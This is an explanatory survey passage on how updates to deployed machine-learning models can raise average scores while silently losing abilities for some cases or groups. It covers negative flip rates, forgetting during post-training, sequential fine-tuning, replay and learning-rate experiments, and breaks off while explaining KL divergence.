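# Detecting silent capability tradeoffs in models that keep learning after deployment

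## How an update can raise the average and still make a model worse for some

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers keep changing models after deployment by retraining them on newer data, replacing them with larger ones, or rewriting the instructions and software around them. An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs, and the reference version is the earlier version that developers compare the updated one to.

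Developers mostly approve updates based on a few summary scores, such as the share of test questions the new version answers correctly. That share can rise even when the system gets worse at one task or for one subgroup (cases defined by who or what they concern, such as speakers of one language or images from one scanner). This happens when gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. A silent tradeoff is a loss of this kind that comes with an update but does not show in the scores used to approve it. To avoid one, a developer has to find the loss and establish an upper limit on how large it could be.

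### How deployed models change

The most familiar update is a new version. Companies that sell access to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, release some under dated names such as gpt-4-0613 and don't change those models. They also offer undated names, called aliases, and can replace the model behind an alias without any change to the customer's software. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people's standards for chatbots have shifted, excludes aliases from its comparisons between fixed models.

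Few deployed models change their weights with every conversation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) calls language models "largely static after their initial deployment", and even very fast retraining produces a series of fixed copies. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new copy as often as every five hours. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, treats continual learning in industry as a branching chain of releases, in which developers build models for fields such as law or medicine on a general model, then build models for particular products on those. Moving to a new general model can undo what the models built on the old one had gained, and their developers then have to tune them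 again.

Freezing a model between updates keeps it matched to the evidence collected about it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model file accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to that exact file. Once the weights change, this evidence describes a model that is no longer in use.

On phones, an update may reach only one person. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports a three-month trial in which a small health assistant retrained itself each night on its owner's wearable data. Larger phone models need more memory for this than a phone has. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second network that reads samples of a user's writing and produces an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, without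 training on the phone. Personalisation gives every user a different model, and an average over users can hide users whose model got worse. In one test in *Heirloom* (2026), personal adapters for predicting product ratings scored 6.9 points higher on average than the vendor's general adapter, but they were level with it or worse for three of the 20 users.

The problem also arises in medicine, where a hospital may use a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to pick out scans that show signs of disease. Because the hospital's patients and scanners can change, the manufacturer periodically retrains the classifier on recent cases. Some regulators authorise changes like this in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Factories face a similar difficulty. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models at Bosch that had to cover 25 product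 configurations over five years. New configurations kept arriving while the old ones stayed in operation, and the machines produced too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from the beginning each time.

Developers can also update a model without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own words), the default settings, or the search component that fetches documents for the model to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how many individual queries go wrong when developers replace only that search component. *RADE* (2026) argues for meeting many demands on an assistant outside the weights, since a developer can correct or delete a stored memory without retraining. That makes mistakes easier to undo, though not necessarily less likely. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways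 of adapting language models to a sequence of tasks and finds that methods that rewrite the prompt fit each new stage quickly but do worse on later ones.

### Why new training can overwrite old abilities

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through further training. A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities, so a training step that reduces the error on new examples also changes older abilities that depend on those weights. If the new data don't exercise an older ability, its decline doesn't add to the error that training is reducing, so no later step corrects it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show this at small scale with a model that learned in turn to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits, and add modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. They trace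 forgetting to a missing "retention signal" for the old data and to a shortage of spare capacity, because a small model already trained on a very large amount of text can learn more only by losing some of what it learned before. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, locate much of the damage in the weights a model uses to produce particular words and word fragments, specifically those for words that rarely appear in the new text.

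Forgetting is only one cause of silent tradeoffs. Even if developers train a new model separately instead of updating the old one, the two will disagree on individual cases, and replacing the old model will break some things that used to work.

### Counting what an update breaks

Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon introduced the usual way of counting these breakages in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classification. The method runs both versions on the same test cases and compares the results case by case. A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test cases. Retention is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right, so each negative flip lowers it.

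In an invented example, the old version of a model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right, and the new version gets 810.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 (negative flips) |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 (positive flips) | 130 |

Accuracy has risen by one point, from 80% to 81%. The negative flip rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, and retention is 740 in 800, or 92.5%. The one-point gain is the positive flip rate of 7% minus the negative flip rate of 6%. The two accuracy figures give only this difference and put almost no limit on how many cases got worse. The new version makes 190 errors, and judging by accuracy alone, anywhere from none to all of them could be on cases that the old version handled correctly.

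Real models behave like the example. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image network, identical except for their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips divide evenly between the two directions, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of about 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Even going from AlexNet, an early image network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a rate of about 3%. A developer can reduce the rate to zero by shipping the old model again, so a low rate means little unless accuracy also holds up.

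In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the negative flip rate to language models. (In software engineering, a "regression" is something that worked before an update and fails after it.) They trained BERT, an early language model, on several text classification tasks and then updated it in various ways. When the task was to recognise duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain. Changing only the random seed also produced negative flips on every task they tried.

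Published negative flip rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the rate as negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right, which is 100% minus retention. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. In the invented example, the first definition gives 7.5% and the second gives 6%. The gap widens when the old version was less accurate. Sheng and Lu compared the open model Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, on 3,000 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the newer model got 365 of the 1,245 questions the older one had answered correctly wrong. That is 29.3% by their definition and 12.2% of all the questions. The difference was larger when they compared versions 0.2 and 0.3 of a Mistral model on 5,000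 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the newer version failed on 248 of the 449 problems the older one had solved, which is 55% of those problems and about 5% of the full set.

Yan and colleagues also report a "relative" rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently. In the invented example, the expected rate is 80% times 19%, or 15.2%, so the relative rate is about 39%. The relative rate helps compare training methods across tests of different difficulty, but it is a poor guide to how many users will notice a change.

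Some flips are also less worrying than others. If the old model was close to guessing on some questions, nearly any change will flip a few of those answers. Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice tests, the negative flips did cluster among answers the old model had given with low confidence. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so the flips can't be dismissed as just lucky guesses by the old model.

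### When the losses fall on one group

The negative flip rate measures how many cases an update breaks, but not how they are distributed. Sixty negative flips scattered over 1,000 cases may cause many people only minor trouble. If the flips are concentrated in one subgroup, the update has made the system noticeably worse for that group, even though the total may be the same.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases concern patients whose scans come from an older machine. The old version gets 45 of them right and the new version 35. Accuracy for this group falls by 20 points, from 90% to 70%, but this lowers the overall average by only one point, because a subgroup moves the average by its own change multiplied by its share of the cases, here 5%. If the new version also has a net gain of 20 cases among the other 950, the total rises from 800 right to 810. This is the same one-point improvement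 as in the earlier example, and the two-by-two table could be the same in both.

The smaller a group is, the less its results affect the average. If a model went from getting all five cases in a group right to getting them all wrong, this would take only half a percentage point off its overall score on 1,000 cases, which developers could easily put down to chance. Reporting the group's score separately would show the drop, but only if someone had thought to mark those cases as a group, and five cases are very little to judge by.

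### Detecting, bounding and explaining a loss

Detecting a loss means showing that the new version does worse somewhere, while bounding it means showing that any loss is no larger than a stated size. Release decisions usually depend on the bound. The developer decides in advance the largest acceptable loss against the reference version, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin, and then checks whether the evidence rules out anything larger. A test can find no loss without ruling out an unacceptable one. For example, a version that fails on 3% of a certain kind of case still has a better than one-in-five chance of getting 50 such cases right in a row. A large enough test can also clearly detect a loss and show that it is too small to matter.

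Neither result explains why the score fell. The model may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but use it less readily. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictitious people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then briefly trained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of them right. When they repeated this after all the new training, it still got 96% right. The brief training contained none of the test answers, so the model must have retained them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) find that a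 model can reversibly lose access to facts and slowly lose individual facts in the same training run. They conclude that accuracy at any one moment cannot distinguish the two processes.

Whether an update has hidden an ability or erased it matters to the developer, though not to a user who gets a wrong answer. A changed prompt or a little retraining may restore a hidden ability, but an erased one has to be taught again.

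Developers sometimes also accept a loss of capability on purpose. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning its models did in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long waits were making the program look frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, and a notice in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default, but some began to report that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. The model weights had not changed, and the company had known that intelligence would drop, but it had misjudged how much this would matter to users.

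## Experiments that measure what language models forget

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, then make it usable through post-training. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Many recent models then go through reasoning training, where they practise working through problems in writing before they answer. Each stage is an update, and its reference version is the model as it was before that stage. Researchers who have both versions can ask them the same questions and count how many answers changed.

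*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting in nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Most of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1 family and have 3 to 32 billion weights. The main text counts 12 public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, while an appendix lists 18. The benchmarks divide into about 100 subjects and tasks. The researchers ran every test at least three times because the models choose their words partly at random.

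They count losses question by question, since knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They use "forgetting" to mean the negative flip rate, measured as a share of all questions, and "backward transfer" to mean the positive flip rate. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model lost 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%, so its average score rose by only about half a point even though more than a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Cho and colleagues found an even closer balance in another experiment, where losses of 3.56% and gains of 3.61% left accuracy almost unchanged.

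### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, which complicates the count. If a model guesses correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards, the result is a negative flip, but the model hasn't forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips of this kind to expect and subtract them (the Llama figures above are after the correction). They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so the share of questions a model got right by luck is its error rate divided by k − 1. For a flip to happen by chance, the old version must have been lucky and the new version must be wrong:

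chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% with no positive flips, making the negative flip rate 10%. The old version's 20% error rate implies that it answered 6.7% of the questions correctly by guessing. Multiplying this by the new version's 30% error rate gives 2%, so the corrected loss is 10% − 2% = 8%. The paper and its conference version both give about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.

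The formula for chance gains multiplies the same quantities, so the correction subtracts equal amounts from the losses and the gains. The net change stays the same unless the subtraction would take either one below zero. The example is therefore a little odd, because a model that guessed afresh each time should also have produced about 2% positive flips, and the example has none.

If anything, the correction probably removes too little. It uses the new version's error rate over the whole test, which is 30%, but the questions the old version guessed on are likely to be hard for the new version too. If the new version also guessed on all of them, it would miss three quarters of them, and chance would account for 5 points of the loss instead of 2. A model that can rule out some wrong options will also guess right more than one time in four.

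To separate flips from noise, Harmon and colleagues also made a stricter count that included only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. The two measures rose and fell together across the tests, so the comparisons between kinds of training are fairly trustworthy, though the individual percentages may be somewhat high.

### Where the losses and gains gathered

The table gives the corrected figures for the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 and for the reasoning training that turned a Qwen2.5 base model into QwQ-32B. Each number is a percentage of all the questions in the group.

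| Group of tests | Llama 3.1 (8B), lost | Llama 3.1 (8B), gained | QwQ (32B), lost | QwQ (32B), gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
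| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| Overall | 10.8 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

Most of the other models that started from a base model showed a similar pattern, with losses concentrated in culture and knowledge and gains in mathematics and logic. These results do not establish that models lost knowledge of the world as they improved at mathematics, because the category labels are broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about whether sentences on sport are plausible and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes an object-counting task, a reading-comprehension test and two sets of general questions. The tests that cover the widest range of facts, dozens of school and university subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, are mostly under liberal arts and under science and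 technology, where the losses were much smaller. The researchers also grouped tests partly because they had shown similar trends, which would make the groups look more different from one another than groups fixed in advance.

The gains may not all be new knowledge. The researchers showed base models a few worked examples, only to teach them the answer format, and gave the instruction-tuned models plain instructions. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from models following instructions better, and their measure can't separate this from new knowledge. It also counts a fact as forgotten when a model still holds it but fails to produce it.

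Most of the combinations lost less than 10% of the questions, which the researchers class as low, and only two lost more than 20%. They contrast this with earlier experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples), many of which reported severe forgetting, and conclude that the training pipelines in common use do far less damage. They do not find the damage negligible, however, and Llama's 10.8% loss is about a fifth of the questions that, by their estimate, the model had truly known. These are also released models, and their developers had presumably tried other versions and dropped the ones that came out badly.

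### Losses outside factual recall

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for losses that a test of facts would miss. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained each one further on legal or medical material mixed with a good deal of general material. Their evaluation draws on 28 benchmarks and covers what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They report each result as a change relative to the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as a loss of 10%.

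Their opening example is close to a pure silent tradeoff. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. A developer who looked only at the first two scores would have approved the model.

Multilingual ability was among the worst affected overall. Instruction tuning on legal data lowered the Llama models' multilingual score by 29.4%. This score averages over ten languages in one test and six in another, so the drop could reflect a moderate loss in every language or a collapse in a few. The models also got worse at keeping to what had been said earlier in longer conversations, by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Their ability to use information supplied in the prompt and stay faithful to it barely declined.

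Default behaviour changed even more, but it's harder to say how many of the changes are losses. Instruction tuning cut the Gemma models' score for length and detail by 39.3% and the Llama models' by 35.8%, and some users would be glad of shorter answers. In another test, the researchers cut off the end of a long prompt, including the question, and measured how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. The Gemma models' score fell by 54.9%. Whether refusing is worse than attempting an answer depends on the product. Thede and colleagues accept that not every change is harmful, but they still count changes like these as forgetting in their averages. The drop in safety is more clearly a loss, as even the gentler of their two training methods made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

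That gentler method was direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and trains it to favour the better one, while discouraging it from moving far from the original model. When the researchers matched the two methods for amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings, the model lost less than 3% on average with preference training and up to 12.7% with instruction tuning. Preference training after instruction tuning also reversed some of the losses. The Llama models' coverage of the points a good answer should contain had fallen by 14.1%, and it ended 4.8% above where it began. This recovery suggests that some of the ability had been hidden rather than erased, as with the facts about fictitious people that Zheng and colleagues' model could still produce after a little retraining. However, the preference data could also have taught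 the model to write fuller answers.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between learning from example solutions and learning from rewards. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Thede and colleagues, because reward-based training and preference training are different methods, and because the models Harmon and colleagues compared also differed in starting point, data and size. Thede and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their study is better evidence that the method matters. They also tried a form of reward-based training on their medium-sized models. These models lost about as little ability on average as with preference training, though some became noticeably worse at following instructions.

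Mathematics performance also moved in opposite directions in the two studies. It was the main source of gains for Harmon and colleagues, whereas in *CapTrack* the drop in knowledge and skills after instruction tuning came mainly from mathematics and programming. This is probably because the studies started from different models. A base model can gain a lot from learning to set out its working, while a model that has already been through instruction tuning has already made that gain and can only lose it.

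### Updating a model several times in a row

Deployed models usually go through more than one update. *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of a series of updates by training a model on ten biomedical datasets one after another. The tasks included answering research questions, checking health claims, identifying drug interactions, and labelling articles about COVID-19 by topic. Each dataset supplied at most 1,000 training examples and 500 test questions, and the researchers ran the series in eight orders. Most of their results are for T5-base, a model with only 222 million weights.

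The experiments tested several ways of protecting earlier tasks, but the simplest procedure was to train on each new dataset alone. With that procedure, accuracy on the earlier tasks ended 32 to 58 points below its level just after the model learned them, and average accuracy over all ten tasks ended between 19% and 36%. The same model reached 75% to 77% when trained on all ten datasets together, so it had enough capacity for all the tasks, and the loss came from learning them in turn. The size of the loss varied only because of the order of the datasets, so testing one sequence of updates is a poor way to predict the effect of another.

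The losses were usually largest in topic labelling and smaller in question answering and in identifying relations such as drug interactions. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because an article can have several topics and an answer gets no credit unless it lists all of them and no others.

Some of the final scores are so low that forgotten knowledge probably doesn't fully explain them. Guessing among the permitted answers would score 50% on two of the datasets, 33% on a third and 25% on a fourth. An average of 19% over all ten suggests that on several tasks the model had stopped choosing from the permitted answers, perhaps because it was giving labels from a more recent task.

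Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used a shorter series of tasks and models small enough for a laptop. They trained one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all with about a billion weights or fewer. Each model had a single adapter, which they trained on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task: judging whether central-bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They tested each model on all three tasks after every step, then repeated the experiment with the task order reversed.

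| Model | Average accuracy before training | After central-bank task | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 40% | 52% | 44% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 43% | 54% | 58% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8B) | 38% | 52% | 61% | 59% |

Gemma, Llama and Qwen went through identical training on a series of tasks. Gemma ended up worse than it started. Llama's result better illustrates a silent tradeoff, because its average rose by 6 points over the series while its arithmetic accuracy fell from 51% to 24%. Qwen improved slightly on the earlier tasks as it learned the later ones. An update procedure that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

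Training on arithmetic lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points in that one step, possibly because the training answers consisted only of the final number. The models could have learned to give a number straight away, without working the problem out first. If so, they lost a helpful habit, and their underlying grasp of arithmetic may have changed much less than their scores.

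Paula and colleagues also tried a warning signal that doesn't require correct answers to compare against. They kept a fixed set of reference prompts out of training, and after each step they compared the model's next-word probabilities on those prompts with the original model's. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Arithmetic training caused the largest increase in every model. Gemma reached the highest divergence, about 8, compared with 3 to 4 for the other two models.

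Across all 18 checkpoints, greater drift correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68), but the correlation was strong in the original task order (−0.85) and weak in the reversed one (−0.29). Qwen finished the original series with a drift of 3.3 and the highest accuracy of the three models. A developer can use drift to identify a model that has changed a lot and deserves a closer look, but not to determine whether the change is for the worse or to put an upper bound on the loss.

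### Why the studies disagree about severity

Taken alone, *MedCL-Bench* suggests that updating a language model nearly destroys it, while the results from Harmon and colleagues suggest that most updates do modest harm. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to differences in how the teams count forgetting.

| Study | Training | Size of models | What the number measures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
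| Harmon and colleagues | Released models, from light reasoning training to large-scale retraining | 3 to 32 billion | Share of all questions lost, gains not subtracted | 1.3% to 28.8% |
| Thede and colleagues | One round of instruction tuning, half on general material | 4 to 80 billion | Average change relative to the original scores | Up to 12.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Ten datasets in turn, with no protection | 222 million | Net fall in accuracy on earlier tasks | 32 to 58 points |
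| Paula and colleagues | Three tasks in turn, in the original order | 0.8 to 1 billion | Net fall in accuracy on earlier tasks | From a 3-point gain to a 19-point loss |

Putting both sets of figures on the same scale would widen the gap between them. The biomedical figures are net, so any gains on the earlier tasks have already offset some of the losses. Harmon and colleagues' figures count only losses, and on a net basis many of their models improved. The two teams also measured the forgetting of different things. The biomedical model lost skills it had just learned from 1,000 examples or fewer, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge that models had learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it presumably many times over. Such knowledge may well be harder to lose.

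Training a model only on narrow data seems to risk more forgetting, but adding variety doesn't reliably protect any particular ability. In the biomedical series, each step contained one narrow task and nothing to preserve the others. Harmon and colleagues' worst results also came from narrow training. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics problems, lost 28.8% of the questions and gained 4.2%, and two models trained on programming problems lost 17.7% and 14.9%. Models trained on a wider mix of reasoning problems mostly lost less, but these models also differ in other ways. In a more careful test in *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with an equal amount of general-purpose training data and found no consistent benefit, as some abilities held up better and others worse. Removing the general material from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

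Model size alone does not predict how much a model will lose in an update, though very small models may well be more fragile. In one family of reasoning models that Harmon and colleagues tested, the loss shrank from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion. Among models with extra training on program code, it stayed between 6.4% and 8.0% with no clear trend. *CapTrack* found no consistent effect of size between 4 and 80 billion weights. In the biomedical series, a model with 4 billion weights retained earlier tasks better under many of the training methods, but the researchers had the resources to test only one order of the datasets, and order had made a large difference in the main experiment. Paula and colleagues tested three models of about the same size, and the results ranged from a small gain to a severe loss.

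Another part of the disagreement arises because models can forget the expected answer format, which is easy to mistake for lost knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models without worked examples, forgetting looked severe, but many of the answers were inside a block of program code where the scoring software couldn't find them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed most of the apparent loss. Other models answered with a number when the test wanted a letter. The team then had a second language model pick out the intended answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but left the general trends in place.

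If other software reads the model's output, an answer in the wrong format is a failure, so a strict score is right for deciding whether to release the update. A developer who wants to repair the model also needs the lenient score, which ignores format, to see how much of the loss is due to format alone.

These experiments do not establish how much the most widely used systems forget. A before-and-after comparison requires both versions of a model, and companies that sell access to a model seldom release the version from before post-training, so the four teams used models whose weights anyone can download. Most of these are small, and the largest has 80 billion weights. Harmon and colleagues, whose study is the broadest, also had no control over how their models were trained, which limits what they can say about causes. They found no single factor that explained the losses after large-scale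 reasoning training.

The benchmarks are also only stand-ins for real use, because they give every question the same weight, while a product may receive one kind of request thousands of times a day and another kind never. A 2% loss on a benchmark could fall entirely on questions that the product's users would never ask, or on the one task that most of them rely on. To find out which, a developer would have to run both versions of the model on a sample of the product's real requests.

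## Experiments on making updates lose less

A method for reducing forgetting is useful only if the model still learns the new task, so each experiment needs to measure both the gain on the new task and the loss elsewhere. Most methods either keep old material in the training data or limit how much training can change the model. Another approach is to accept that the new version will fail on some cases the old one handled, and try to catch those failures in use.

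### Replay that the model writes itself

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so training also corrects any decline in the old abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect in a simplified model whose outputs are a blend of old and new behaviour. In that model, training on new examples alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, but if a fifth of the examples are old, the old behaviour ends up making up a fifth of the blend.

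Developers often no longer have the original training data, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, therefore tested whether a model can write its own replay material, and whether replaying a few tasks also protects others. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and described four tasks to preserve: general-knowledge questions, picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, school mathematics problems, and yes-or-no questions about a text. A frozen copy of the old model generated questions and answers from each description. Software checked the format, but nobody checked that the answers were right. The researchers trained the model on this material mixed with examples of the new task. They then tested it on four tasks left out of the replay: science questions, pronoun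 puzzles, everyday physics and arithmetic word problems.

In the clearest test, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to label the stance that Chinese texts take on a topic. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Gain on the new task | Average change on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | +27.8 | −4.3 |
| New examples and one old task | +27.7 | −4.0 |
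| New examples and four old tasks, from stored data | +27.9 | +0.9 |
| New examples and four old tasks, written by the model | +27.9 | +1.1 |

Replaying one task hardly helped, while replaying four removed the average loss without hurting performance on the new task. When the new task was answering medical exam questions, replaying examples the model had written itself worked better than replaying stored data. The 4-billion-weight model lost 3.5 points on the held-out tasks without replay and 1.3 points with stored examples, but gained 0.8 points with its own. Training on its own answers may require the model to change less, though the experiment doesn't test this.

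Even here, the averages hide losses. Cho and colleagues measured retention on the held-out tasks in a companion experiment with the same medical questions and settings. With all four tasks in the replay, retention was 96.0% for the largest model and 88.7% for the smallest. The smallest model's average accuracy on those tasks had gone up by 0.6 points with this kind of replay, so the update seemed harmless even though the model lost more than a tenth of its right answers.

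The choice of tasks to replay also matters. Replaying only two of the four tasks lowered retention by 3 to 4 points, even with the better of the two pairs the researchers tried. They then let each model choose two tasks to replay after reading a description and some examples of the new task. The 4-billion-weight model's choices gave 95.7% retention, against 92.9% for random choices, but the smaller models' choices were no better than random.

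Two small trials went badly. In one, a 1.7-billion-weight model proposed additional tasks to replay. It lost 4.5 points on the medical questions it was being trained to answer and 58.8 points on arithmetic word problems. Part of the arithmetic drop was a formatting failure, since the scoring software could find no valid number in 303 of the 512 answers, up from 92 before training. There was no comparison run, so the proposed tasks may not have caused the losses. In the other trial, the smallest model went through two updates in a row. Its worst held-out task fell by 12.7 points with self-written replay and by 8.8 without any replay. Each condition was run only once, but the result gives no reason to assume that protection in one update carries over to the next.

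### Smaller training steps and the price of replay

Developers can also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Cho and colleagues gave the 4-billion-weight model a light update with 256 medical questions, a learning rate of 0.000001 (1e-6) and no replay. Its medical score rose by 1.17 points. On the four held-out tasks, losses of 3.56% and gains of 3.61% nearly cancelled, for a net change of +0.05 points. These figures are not corrected for guessing, and some of the changed answers were probably near-ties. Still, the share of answers the model lost on the held-out tasks was three times its gain on the medical task, and this loss is not visible in the average.

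To see how the learning rate affects both sides of the tradeoff, the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on 1,024 examples of the stance task, twice at each of five rates.

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task | Average held-out change | Worst held-out task | Held-out retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | +12.01 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 97.0% |
| 3e-7 | +3.32 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 94.7% |
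| 1e-6 | +10.45 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 89.6% |
| 3e-6 | +9.67 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 82.2% |
| 1e-5 | −2.05 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 32.9% |

At a learning rate of 1e-6, a developer would see the new task gain more than 10 points and the other tasks lose about 2 on average, but one of them lost nearly 10. The lowest rate did at least as well on the new task and kept far more of the old answers, so the extra forgetting at 1e-6 brought no added gain. The gains are too noisy to rank the rates closely. The two runs at 3e-7 differed by about 10 points, which is why that row looks out of place. Retention varied much less between runs at most rates, and it fell steadily as the rate rose.

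No learning rate is safe for every model and task, so a developer has to search for a good one each time. The highest rate in the table ruined this model, but the larger model learned the same task very well at that rate in the replay experiment. A search that measures only performance on the new task could easily settle on 1e-6.

When the amount of training is fixed, replay can reduce the gain on the new task. In another test, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of the 256 medical examples with existing questions answered by the old model. The average loss on the worst held-out task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, and the share of previously right answers that the model lost fell from 5.7% to 3.5%. The medical gain also shrank, from 1.17 points to 0.49, but with only two runs and about 500 test questions, that difference is three or four questions per run. Some of the protection may also have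 come from training on fewer medical examples rather than from the replay itself.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The previous experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore trains on its own current outputs, which researchers call on-policy data.

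Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model learning mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and on a robot-control model learning to pick up a can. Because training settings also affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

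They explained the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of drift that Paula and colleagues also used. For one prompt, it is

KL(old‖new) = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y)/p_new(y)),

where the sum runs over possible outputs y and p is the probability each version gives them. If the old version gave two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new version gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two versions gives 0.51, so studies have to state the direction they use.

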